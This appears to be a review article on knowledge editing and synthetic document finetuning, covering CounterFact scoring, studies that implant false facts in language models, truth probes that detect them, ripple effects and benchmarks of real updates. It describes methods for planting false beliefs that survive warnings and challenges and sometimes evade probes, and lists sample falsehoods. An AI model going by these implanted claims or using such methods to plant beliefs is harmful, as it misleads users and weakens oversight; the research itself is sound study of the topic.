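| Statement | Truth | Expected presence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | False | Common, common, common | A sample of passages that mention both, sorted into assertions and corrections |
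| President Trump has announced a 500 billion dollar AI infrastructure project called Stargate. | True from January 2025 | Absent, common, absent | The dates of all three training stages, and no passage linking Trump to the project |
| The asteroid 2309 Mr. Spock takes its name from a cat. | True | Rare, rare, possibly present | A small number of passages linking the asteroid to the cat |
| Hogwarts has four houses. | True in the novels | Common, common, absent | Passages that give the number or name all four |
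| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | No such city | Absent, absent, absent | No matches for either name, from an index that does find a known phrase |
| The top drawer of this desk holds eleven paper clips. | True on the day of the count | Absent, absent, absent | A witness to the count, who has not published it |

The Great Wall statement is a common misconception, and its label depends most on reading the matches. If corrections greatly outnumber assertions in this corpus, the statement is closer to the gravity example than we would expect of a common misconception.

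The names of the pretraining and second-stage collections both end in 1124, for November 2024, about two months before Stargate was announced. This supports labeling Stargate a post-cutoff fact, but the final-stage data would have to be checked separately. A search for "Stargate" alone would return a film and several television series. Searching for the asteroid Mr. Spock presents the same problem, since most passages about Mr. Spock concern the *Star Trek* character. A researcher would have to search for the asteroid's number and name together, with and without brackets around the number. Some writers may also have assumed that the asteroid is named directly after the character, and that claim would be a rival to the true one.

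The Norminsk statement should be absent from this model's training data, but researchers have since put it online. A later model may well train on it, and the "absent" label would then be wrong for that model. For the paper clips, a search that doesn't find the claim can support labeling it absent, but someone has to open the drawer to establish that it's true. Whether a model could ever have grounds to believe such a statement is a separate question.

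For a closed commercial model, the truth labels would stay the same, but the evidence that a fact was in the training data would be much weaker. The Great Wall and Hogwarts are famous enough to be in any large corpus. For the asteroid, a researcher could only say that the fact is probably rare, and if the model answered wrongly, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had forgotten the fact or had never been trained on it.

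## Falsehoods that contradict the training data

Most tests of knowledge editing use falsehoods that contradict the training data, because a model may already know a true fact before the edit. If a researcher edits a model to say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model then says so, the edit may have done nothing. An older test set called zsRE has this weakness. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, explain that unedited models often gave high scores to the answers that zsRE's edits should have taught them.

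CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is still a standard benchmark for editing facts in language models. Each edit replaces a well-known answer with a false one. The training text supports the old answer, so a model that comes to prefer the new one must have got it from the edit.

### How CounterFact scores an edit

CounterFact has 21,919 records, drawn from an earlier test set and from Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) lists what each record contains. This made-up record has the same parts:

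| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt (subject and relation) | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" |
| Original answer | basketball |
| New answer | tennis |
| Paraphrase | "The sport in which Michael Jordan made his name is" |
| Neighbourhood prompt | "Scottie Pippen plays the sport of" (still basketball) |
| Generation prompt | "Michael Jordan is best known for" |

The main scores compare how probable the edited model finds two answers. Some answers are longer than others, so Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, average over the tokens of an answer a to a prompt q:

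ℓ(a | q) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, p is the edited model's probability for each token given everything before it, and a lower ℓ means a more probable answer. For edit i, let oᵢ be the original answer, oᵢ* the new one, qᵢ the edit prompt, Pᵢ the set of paraphrases and Nᵢ the set of neighbourhood prompts. Let c(q) be the correct answer to a neighbourhood prompt, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Over n edits, the three scores are:

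Efficacy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ℓ(oᵢ* | qᵢ) < ℓ(oᵢ | qᵢ)]

Generalisation = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σ_{q in Pᵢ} 1[ℓ(oᵢ* | q) < ℓ(oᵢ | q)]

Specificity = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Nᵢ|) Σ_{q in Nᵢ} 1[ℓ(c(q) | q) < ℓ(oᵢ* | q)]

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged, such as the fact that Scottie Pippen played basketball.

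These criteria are easy to meet. Suppose that after the edit the model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.05 and "basketball" 0.04. Then ℓ is about 3.00 for tennis and 3.22 for basketball, and the edit counts as a success, although the model will most likely output something else. Pohl and colleagues tested four editing methods on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first, with 0.866, when they compared the two answers' probabilities, but last, with 0.312, when they required each token of the right answer to be the model's most probable token.

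Recent methods do very well on CounterFact's own measures. Yang and colleagues made 975 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches, then tested the final model on all of them. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy, 90.2% generalisation and 73.3% specificity. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, reached only 33.8% efficacy. They designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, and repeated changes to the same weights can interfere with each other.

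AlphaEdit is supposed to protect other knowledge by keeping each change away from directions in the network used for existing facts. When Yang and colleagues turned this protection off, the scores barely changed. A penalty on large changes to the weights kept the model stable instead.

### What CounterFact cannot show about new truths

All of CounterFact's edits are false and contradict something the model learned in training, so it can't separate the effect of falsity from the effect of contradiction. It also doesn't test whether knowledge editing can keep models up to date, which is how researchers often justify the technique.

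Teaching a model how the asteroid 2309 Mr. Spock got its name is a different task, because there may be no old answer to replace. The efficacy formula can't score the edit without an old answer, oᵢ. A researcher would have to make up a rival answer, and the score would depend on how plausible that answer was.

It's also hard to tell whether a CounterFact score would overstate or understate a method's ability to add new truths. New truths usually fit with what the model already knows, which should make them easier to add than falsehoods. But CounterFact's new answers are familiar ones, such as another sport or city, while a new truth may involve a name the model has never seen. A method could do well on CounterFact and badly at adding new truths, or the reverse.

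### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough test of contradicted falsehoods. They used 24 false claims, which they grouped by how hard they expected each to be to implant:

| Category | Claims | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees fly faster than 80 mph when defending their colony | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
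| Pre-cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Post-cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | Nothing in the training text |

The first three categories contain the falsehoods that contradict the training data. The researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they generated 40,000 synthetic documents, which came to about 20 million tokens and cost about 80 dollars. They compared SDF with their best system prompt and with AlphaEdit on the same claims.

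The categories sort claims by expected difficulty, so they don't correspond exactly to presence in the training data. One egregious claim is that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip sections of code. Few texts would deny this, because hardly anyone would have thought to. The subtle claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios relies on a made-up researcher, Dr. Elena Marconi, so it is partly an invented fact. The experiment compares several kinds of falsehood directly, but it doesn't use matched twins, and the categories also differ in topic and length, so a difference between categories may have more than one cause.

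#### Generality

After SDF, the model used most of the subtle and pre-cutoff claims when a task made them relevant. It also used them in Fermi estimates and in answers to questions about indirect consequences. It used egregious claims less often. Prompting did about as well as SDF on these tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed, even when the researchers gave it many rewordings of each claim.

The trading claim shows the difference. When the researchers asked for a better trading algorithm, the SDF model proposed modelling the traders' supposed instinct and cited Dr. Marconi. The AlphaEdit model also suggested Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but did not mention the instinct. The researchers then asked how much tuition universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated 66 million dollars, citing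 demand created by the false discovery, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models each estimated about 23 million. These single answers only illustrate the pattern, but they suggest that the SDF model had connected the claim to its other information about the economy.

AlphaEdit fails here despite its near-perfect efficacy on CounterFact. The two results come from different studies and models, but they suggest that a method can make a model prefer a false answer without making it reason as if that answer were true.

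#### Robustness

When the researchers told the SDF model to distrust its finetuning, its belief in most claims fell only slightly. The prompted model's belief fell a lot under pressure. Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%, while the other two models gave the true result.

The SDF model also kept affirming most subtle and pre-cutoff claims when a second model argued against them, and when a wrong answer would have caused harm. In tests on Qwen3-32B with six of the claims, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had no consistent effect. The model's answer switched between the true and false versions partway through the reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

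The model's belief in the implanted claims did drop substantially under one kind of challenge, in which the researchers had it run a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most kinds of claim, a search that returned the false account moved the unedited model's belief toward the falsehood to a similar degree. So the drop is better evidence that models readily trust a detailed document than that the implanted belief was weak.

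Egregious claims were the least stable in several other ways:

- **Amount of text.** The more plausible claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious ones kept improving with more. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training, belief in the "ignore below" claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.
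- **Warnings.** The researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others.
- **Side-by-side comparison.** When the model read full accounts of the true and false versions, neither SDF nor prompting could get it to choose the false one reliably for egregious claims.

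The most surprising of these results is that the model learned the plausible claims despite the warning, which it could recognise when asked about it. A warning seems to matter mainly when the model already has strong knowledge that contradicts the text. Slocum and colleagues also found that prior belief predicted much of the variation between claims, so contradiction may not fully explain the egregious category's weakness.

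#### Standard truth probes

The researchers trained their standard truth probe on 200 statements about how to categorise real people, places and things. After SDF, the probe classified most implanted falsehoods as true and most matching truths as false, except for the most egregious claims.

Prompting produced much the same probe result as SDF, yet the prompted model dropped its claims when challenged, so passing the probe doesn't show that a belief is deep. When the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs before they applied the probe, scores fell more for prompting than for SDF, which restored some of the difference between the two methods. Their stricter adversarial probes could still identify most of the implanted falsehoods.

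### Using a law and rejecting it

Llama gave mixed results on the inverse cube law of gravity, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Llama used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong.

The most likely explanation is that SDF added the new law without removing the old one, and the two requests lead the model to recall different laws. When solving a physics problem, the model recalls the inverse cube formula first because of the synthetic documents. The problem doesn't prompt it to check the formula, and Slocum and colleagues note that models don't, by default, question the beliefs they use to answer a query. A request for criticism does prompt a check, and the model can then draw on the inverse square law, which appears many times in its original training data.

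Another example supports the idea that old knowledge survives training on a falsehood. After Qwen3-32B was trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, it mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice, but still recommended 450°F.

The request for criticism also implies that the text contains an error, which might lead the model to pick out the most prominent claim, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the model trained on the Kansas claim what was false in a similar text, it raised a muddled objection about the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Implying an error seems to be enough to make a model reject the claim only when the model has a strong competing belief.

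By Wang and colleagues' behavioural definition, this model doesn't believe in inverse cube gravity, but a study that gave it only physics problems would have concluded that it did.

### Why linked facts make contradiction hard

A false law of gravity contradicts other facts in the training data besides the true law. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a planet in a circular orbit would spiral inwards or outwards after the slightest disturbance, which conflicts with what the model knows about the solar system. A consistent edit would have to change that knowledge too.

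Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six kinds. Suppose a researcher edits a model to believe that the Danube also flows through Spain:

| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Spain is one of the countries on the Danube |
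| Compositionality I | Madrid is the capital of a country on the Danube |
| Compositionality II | The river that runs through Vienna also flows through Spain |
| Subject aliasing | The Donau, the river's German name, flows through Spain |
| Preservation | The Danube still flows through Hungary |
| Relation specificity | The Danube still ends at the Black Sea |

The first four tests check that the change spreads far enough, and the last two check that it doesn't spread too far. Cohen and colleagues found that the main editing methods often failed to make consistent changes. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two compositionality tests, which take two steps of reasoning, and that performance falls as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalisation the most challenging category.

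Part of the difficulty comes from how editing methods treat facts. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Changing what a model believes about the solar system would therefore take a great many.

Stating the new fact in the prompt was the simplest method tested on RippleEdits, and it did best. Slocum and colleagues also found that prompting did well on generality. The RippleEdits result doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because the benchmark includes no challenges to the model's answers.

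RippleEdits also needs careful scoring. Researchers usually have the model write some text and search it for an accepted answer. When Pohl and colleagues did this with GPT-J, the unedited model scored 0.543, higher than all four editing methods. An unedited model can score well because it can pass the tests of what should stay the same, and because an accepted answer can appear in its text by accident. In one of their examples, the model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in". It wrote about the Italian Parliament, then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and "Rome" counted as a correct answer.

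Successfully editing one fact without changing others about the same subject is especially hard. Yang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found a specificity of 72.8% on CounterFact but only 33.4% on RippleEdits. Another method, RLEdit, had a specificity of 82.6% on RippleEdits, but only 6.9% of its edits worked.

### Damage that grows with the size of the change

Editing can also harm knowledge that is logically unrelated to the new claim. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that this happens mainly because models represent some facts similarly, even when people would consider them unrelated. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, tested a related idea in a toy world where they could measure how far each edit departed from what the model had learned.

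They trained a small model from scratch on facts about a world of 2,048 entities, placed around a circle in three different orders. Each fact is about which entity stands one, two, three or four places from another, in either direction. The model's activations for the entities formed a ring. They used ROME to make false edits. For example, if entity 7 follows entity 6, an edit of distance 1 replaces 7 as the answer with the entity next to it, and an edit of distance 4 replaces it with one four places away.

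To measure distortion, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities in the model's activations before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁):

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a table of numbers, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is 0 if nothing moved. The table below gives the average results for facts that the editor was supposed to leave alone:

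| Distance of the edit | Change in recall (percentage points) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Moving one entity by a single place did the model little harm, but moving it by two places severely damaged the model and broke up the ring in its activations, an effect Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. All of these edits were false, so the size of a false change affects how much harm it does.

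The researchers also made corrective edits, which replaced the model's own mistakes with the right answers. These reduced recall by about 22 points on average, far more than false edits of distance 1 and far less than those of distance 2. This is a rare comparison of true and false edits within one experiment, and it gives no sign that an edit does less damage because it is true. But the comparison isn't a fair one, because the researchers didn't match the corrective and false edits for distance.

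A similar pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers used MEMIT to teach it false month arithmetic. For example, eight months after January is September, and the edits changed the answer to August, July or June. They made 36 edits at each distance from the true answer. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the edits distorted the ring that months form in the model's activations, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Both experiments used methods that edit weights directly, so they don't show whether SDF causes the same damage.

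### Is a counterfactual edit a sensible task?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that these edits have right answers. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that researchers have borrowed their goal from belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational thinker should respond to new information, without solving its problems. They list twelve problems. One is that researchers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences.

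Nishi and colleagues give the example of a researcher who edits a model to believe that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, was the most valuable player in American basketball in 1998. The edit doesn't determine whether the model should now also believe that Jordan's team missed the finals that year, or that Miller played for that team. A person would learn such a thing from evidence, such as a corrected record, which would help settle these other questions, but an edit supplies the conclusion without any evidence.

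Resisting the edit may even be rational. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against an inverse cube law of gravity. It then reads a source that asserts the law, and the source is a thousand times more likely to do so if the law is true than if it is false. The odds should fall to a thousand to one against, so the model should still reject the law, and a benchmark that rewards it for changing its mind rewards poor reasoning.

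But researchers don't always want a rational response. A developer who wants to replace a model's knowledge of a poison with harmless errors needs the model to accept a falsehood despite the evidence against it, and contradicted falsehoods test whether it will. They are also useful as a control, since a model can't pass the test from prior knowledge.

SDF partly addresses the complaint about consequences, because the universe context specifies some of them in advance and researchers can check the model against it. But a description of several paragraphs can't cover every consequence, and the researchers choose which ones to include.

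The reply doesn't support using CounterFact to test updating. Each CounterFact record gives one false sentence and doesn't specify what else would be true if that sentence were. By contrast, when the world changes, as when a country elects a new prime minister, a researcher can look up what else changed and what stayed the same.

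## Events after the training cutoff

A post-cutoff fact is a statement, true or false, about an event dated after the model's training text ends. Nothing in the model can depend on the event's outcome. If a model from 2023 rates the true result of a 2024 election as more believable than a false one, the true result was more predictable. Post-cutoff facts therefore give researchers falsehoods that the training text doesn't contradict. They are also the natural test of whether an editing method can keep a model up to date.

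### Types of post-cutoff fact

Facts from after the training cutoff differ in how they relate to the training data. A new event may involve a subject the training data covers well, as when a famous actor dies. It may involve a subject that didn't exist before the cutoff, such as a new company. Or it may replace an answer the model learned, as when a country changes its head of government.

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, counted how often each type occurs. They compared copies of Wikidata from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023 and sorted 327,688 changes with hand-written rules:

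| Type of change | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact about a known subject | A date of death for someone alive in 2021 | 156,638 | 48% |
| New subject | ChatGPT is a language model | 132,857 | 41% |
| Replacement of an old answer | The US head of government changes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden | 32,875 | 10% |
| End of an old answer, with no replacement | A player leaves a team | 2,798 | 1% |
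| Other | | 2,520 | 1% |

The number of new facts about known subjects is probably too high, because Wikidata's volunteers may have recorded some old facts, such as the population of a small village, only after January 2021. For new subjects, the researchers guarded against this by requiring a creation date after the first copy.

Every edit in CounterFact, the most common benchmark, replaces an old answer, but such replacements make up only a tenth of real changes. A model has the least evidence about new subjects, often only a name, so nobody could expect a model trained before ChatGPT existed to identify ChatGPT as real in a test like Sutradhar and Roger's, where the task is to tell real entities from fictional ones.

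### Labels that expire

Whether a fact is post-cutoff depends on the model, so the label may no longer apply when researchers switch to a newer one. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024. This was a post-cutoff falsehood for Llama 3.3, but it is a contradicted falsehood for a model trained on text from 2025, which reports the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government many times. If SDF then implanted the claim less well, a researcher might conclude that newer models resist false beliefs better and overlook that the newer model's training data contradicts the claim.

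True facts also stop being new to models trained later. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, includes a set of real updates called MQuAKE-T, based on copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. One update changes the British head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered 60.8% of the two-step questions correctly before any editing. They suspect that its training data already included many of the updated facts. The scoring inflates this result somewhat, because a model gets credit if it answers any of three wordings correctly, but under the same rule Qwen scored only 1.5% on counterfactual edits.

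An update can also become false later. Sunak left office in July 2024, so an editor that succeeds on this item now inserts an outdated fact into the model. In the American example, the old answer is Trump and the new one is Biden. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so a model that never received the update has been correct again since then, but only by coincidence.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues chose January 2021 as their starting date so that their new facts would postdate the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J and several other open models. They published their code so that others can build a version of the dataset for a later corpus.

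### Implanting false events

SDF worked well on the five false claims about post-cutoff events that Slocum and colleagues tested. The finetuned model used the claims in practical tasks, and it usually couldn't say what was wrong with a text that assumed them. But the unedited model's answers also often agreed with the claims.

The researchers explain why in a footnote. They started from true events that had made the news, which tend to be surprising, and wrote false versions in which the events did not happen. Few people expected Assad's government to fall that month, so a model trained on older text should assign a high probability to its survival. The false claim describes the situation before the event, and the training text supports it.

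The published list doesn't always make the false version clear. It describes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers as they really happened, so presumably the model learned a version in which they didn't. For the clear claims, such as those about Assad and tariffs that never took effect, no training text contradicted the falsehood, and the training data made it somewhat plausible. The experiment can't show which of these two conditions made the claims easy to implant. Separating them would require testing false events that sound unlikely.

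Refusals make the scores harder to interpret because the scores count only the answers the models gave. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about these events, the unedited model declined to answer about 50% of the time, saying that the event came after its training cutoff. The finetuned model declined about 20% of the time.

Suppose each model gets the same 100 questions. The unedited model answers 50 and gives the false version in 35 of them, for a score of 70%. The finetuned model answers 80 and gives the false version in 76, for a score of 95%. The score rises by 25 points, but the number of false answers more than doubles. The two scores also cover different sets of questions, since the finetuned model answers some that the unedited one declined.

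When asked about a false version of an event after its cutoff, the best answer an unedited model can give is "I don't know, that was after my cutoff." It would give the same answer about the true version, so counting refusals as disbelief wouldn't solve the problem. It would be fairest to report the share of refusals next to the score.

### The adversarial probe test

The strongest evidence that SDF can implant false events deeply comes from the adversarial probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones.

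The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B because implanting so many facts in the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. They trained it on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each, or 1.6 million in total. To save money, they left out the ordinary web pages they usually mix in. They then recorded the model's activations at layer 15 for true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about these 40 facts and 20 others that they hadn't implanted.

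If the researchers had trained the probe only on implanted falsehoods and ordinary truths, it could have succeeded by detecting traces of synthetic training. Including implanted truths prevents this, because a probe using this shortcut would label them false. The researchers used facts they had not implanted to check that the probe also works on ordinary knowledge.

The researchers tested each probe on the one topic they had left out of its training. The probe could therefore detect the falsehood in that topic only if that falsehood shared some feature with the ones in the other topics.

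The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of the post-cutoff ones and three of the five pre-cutoff ones. The researchers then made detection easier by removing the implanted truths from the probes' training data, so the probes could also use traces of synthetic training. The probes then detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods but still missed every post-cutoff one. These results directly compare pre-cutoff and post-cutoff falsehoods within one model, though the claims also differ in plausibility and topic.

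#### Detection and disbelief

A probe that picks out an implanted falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the model might represent the claim as recent, unusual or typical of a certain style of document and still treat it as true. People can often tell something they read last week from something they learned at school without doubting either.

Slocum and colleagues found signs of this when they examined one of their probes with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks activations down into many narrower features, which researchers interpret by reading the passages that activate them most. Some of the features the probe relied on concerned falsehood, such as one for conspiracy theories and one for geographical errors. But another responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to crawl around the Moon, and others responded to whether something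 was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe was partly detecting this.

Inferring belief from a probe's failure is also risky, especially for post-cutoff facts. The model's original training data doesn't cover these events, so nothing in it contradicts the false versions. Most of the other implanted falsehoods do contradict something in that data, and a probe trained on them may have learned to detect the conflict. If so, it would miss a false event however weakly the model believed it. A fairer test would implant the true version of the same events in a second model and compare the probe's scores on the two models.

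### Prompt-conditioned SDF

Sutradhar and Roger's method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model to believe any fact placed in a prompt tag. This avoids the separate training run that ordinary SDF needs for each set of facts.

Claude wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, divided equally among egregious, subtle, pre-cutoff and post-cutoff facts. It also wrote up to 500 short documents for each fact, all of which assumed the fact was true. Qwen3-8B was then given a fact inside a tag, followed by one of its documents, and trained to predict only the document. The tagged fact helped with that prediction, so the model learned to write as if tagged facts were true.

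Training on these documents alone had side effects, so the researchers added other examples. Some had true facts in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Others paired ordinary requests with the original model's answers, and had an empty tag, an irrelevant fact in the tag, or no tag. These taught the model to behave normally when it had no relevant fact to use.

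The researchers tested the model on facts it hadn't seen in training. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

The paper defines the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An appendix reports lower rates for the same models, 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, when responses that mention either one are explicitly excluded. The main figures may therefore include some of those responses. Because the researchers' own test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, the appendix also reports tests on false claims from two public datasets. On those claims, the stricter rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

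The results also depend on the model. After training on 1,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt. The larger model seems to mostly follow the tag.

#### Evidence from activations and from arguments

The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, suggests that the smaller model doesn't internally represent tagged facts as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked at the ten most prominent words at each layer just after the model had read the fact, and counted those meaning "false" or "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After prompt-conditioned SDF, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010.

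Only part of that drop comes from belief in the tagged facts. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained model still produced far fewer of these words than the original model, though more than it did with the tag. The training had made it generally less likely to register falsehoods in a system prompt.

When a user challenged a false fact twice, the trained model kept asserting it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The lens didn't predict which facts the trained model would keep asserting (correlation 0.03). Training changed both the activations and the conversations, but they don't seem to measure the same thing.

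#### The post-cutoff exception

Prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF on Fermi estimates and questions about a fact's consequences for every category except post-cutoff facts. These lagged on every evaluation, even after further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no prior knowledge of the events, so it attributes the facts to the prompt.

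This reverses the result from ordinary SDF, where false events were among the easiest claims to implant. One reason is that the scoring penalizes the model for attributing a claim to the prompt. Suppose the tag says that Tom Hanks retired from acting in February 2026, and the model answers, "According to the facts provided, Hanks has retired." This counts as a failure even if the model relies on the retirement in everything else it writes. Yet the attribution is correct, since a model trained on older text could only have learned about the retirement from the tag. Ordinary SDF avoids this problem because it puts the fact in the weights, so there is no prompt to mention.

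A claim about the past is also easier for the model to mistake for a memory. When the tag contained a claim about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this. Its training data includes a great deal about the film, so one more detail fits easily with the rest. The training data has no comparable information about 2026, but in one transcript the model still claimed to remember Hanks's retirement and made up a name for his pottery studio.

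The two studies also used different kinds of false events. Slocum and colleagues mostly denied surprising events that had happened, while Sutradhar and Roger invented surprising events. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's claims, the physics laboratory CERN discovers a force that acts only on particles moving faster than 90% of the speed of light. Others conflict with the training text in smaller ways. The Hanks claim gives his age as 67, but he was born in July 1956 and would have been 69. One claim is dated December 2026, after the paper was written, so its "false" label was a prediction, though very likely to be correct.

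These differences may explain some of the reversal between the studies. They can't explain why prompt-conditioned SDF did worse than ordinary SDF in the 2026 paper, because that paper tested both methods on the same facts. Attribution to the prompt more likely explains that gap, but the paper doesn't test it separately. Researchers could do so by changing only a claim's date, so that CERN makes the same announcement in 2021 in one version and in 2026 in the other. This comparison would still be imperfect, since a model may doubt a major discovery from 2021 that it has never read about.

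### Benchmarks of real updates

Researchers usually collect true updates by comparing dated copies of Wikipedia or Wikidata. *TemporalWiki* (2022), an early benchmark of this kind, cautions that not every edit to these sites reflects a change in the world. *MQuAKE* found that most of the differences between its two copies of Wikidata were changes in classification. For example, the *Encyclopédie* was reclassified from "encyclopedia" to "written work". To get real changes, the paper uses six hand-picked relations, all concerning who holds a position.

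*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger benchmark, WikiBigEdit. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, and an automatic process can keep extending it. One question asks which continent Krasnodar is in, and another asks who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. These Wikidata entries changed or first appeared in 2024, but the facts are much older.

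Dates were available for only 10,409 of the WikiBigEdit questions, about 2%. Most of these concern recent events, but many concern older ones. All five models tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. An overall WikiBigEdit score therefore combines post-cutoff facts with older facts that a model may have seen rarely or never, and researchers can't use dates to separate the two for most questions.

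Thede and colleagues also report that editing methods performed poorly with so many updates. Looking up facts when the model receives a question, or further finetuning combined with merging model weights, could work better. High scores on CounterFact for small batches of edits don't predict how well an editing method will handle months of real changes.

The answers in real updates are also more varied. Ammar Khodja and colleagues made a smaller version of WikiFactDiff, containing only replacements, for comparison with CounterFact. CounterFact has 870 different answers across 21,919 edits, all of them entities such as cities or sports. The smaller WikiFactDiff has 12,491 answers across 10,412 updates, and more than half are numbers, dates or text. An editing method that can replace one familiar city with another may still work poorly for a new population figure.

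### The same editors on real and counterfactual updates

Li and colleagues ran the same six editors on real updates from MQuAKE-T and counterfactual updates from another part of MQuAKE. Five of the editors were existing methods, and the sixth, CODE, was their own. Besides accuracy, they measured self-refutation, in which a model gives the new answer and then takes it back. For instance, an edited model might say that cricket began in Australia, then explain that it really began in England. They counted self-refutation only for edits where the model had given the new answer to a direct question.

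The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two-step questions, in percent:

| Editor | Accuracy, counterfactual | Accuracy, real | Self-refutation, counterfactual | Self-refutation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 52.3 | – | – |
| AdaLoRA | 19.8 | 84.0 | 47.3 | 16.4 |
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 53.3 | 24.2 | 6.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 5.4 |
| EMMET | 18.5 | 52.8 | 22.9 | 4.2 |
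| WISE | 35.0 | 67.8 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 85.3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Every editor reached higher accuracy on real updates than on counterfactual ones, but the unedited model already answered more than half of the real-update questions correctly. AlphaEdit raised accuracy by 12.5 points on counterfactual updates and only 2.5 on real ones. Real updates therefore look easier when measured by final accuracy, but harder when measured by improvement over the unedited model.

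Every editor in the table produced less self-refutation on real updates than on counterfactual ones. That could be because the new answers are true, because they are more plausible, or because the model had already learned them. With AlphaEdit on Qwen-2.5, however, the two rates were nearly equal (30.1% and 30.8%), and editing in true facts lowered the model's accuracy on real updates from 60.8% to 44.3%.

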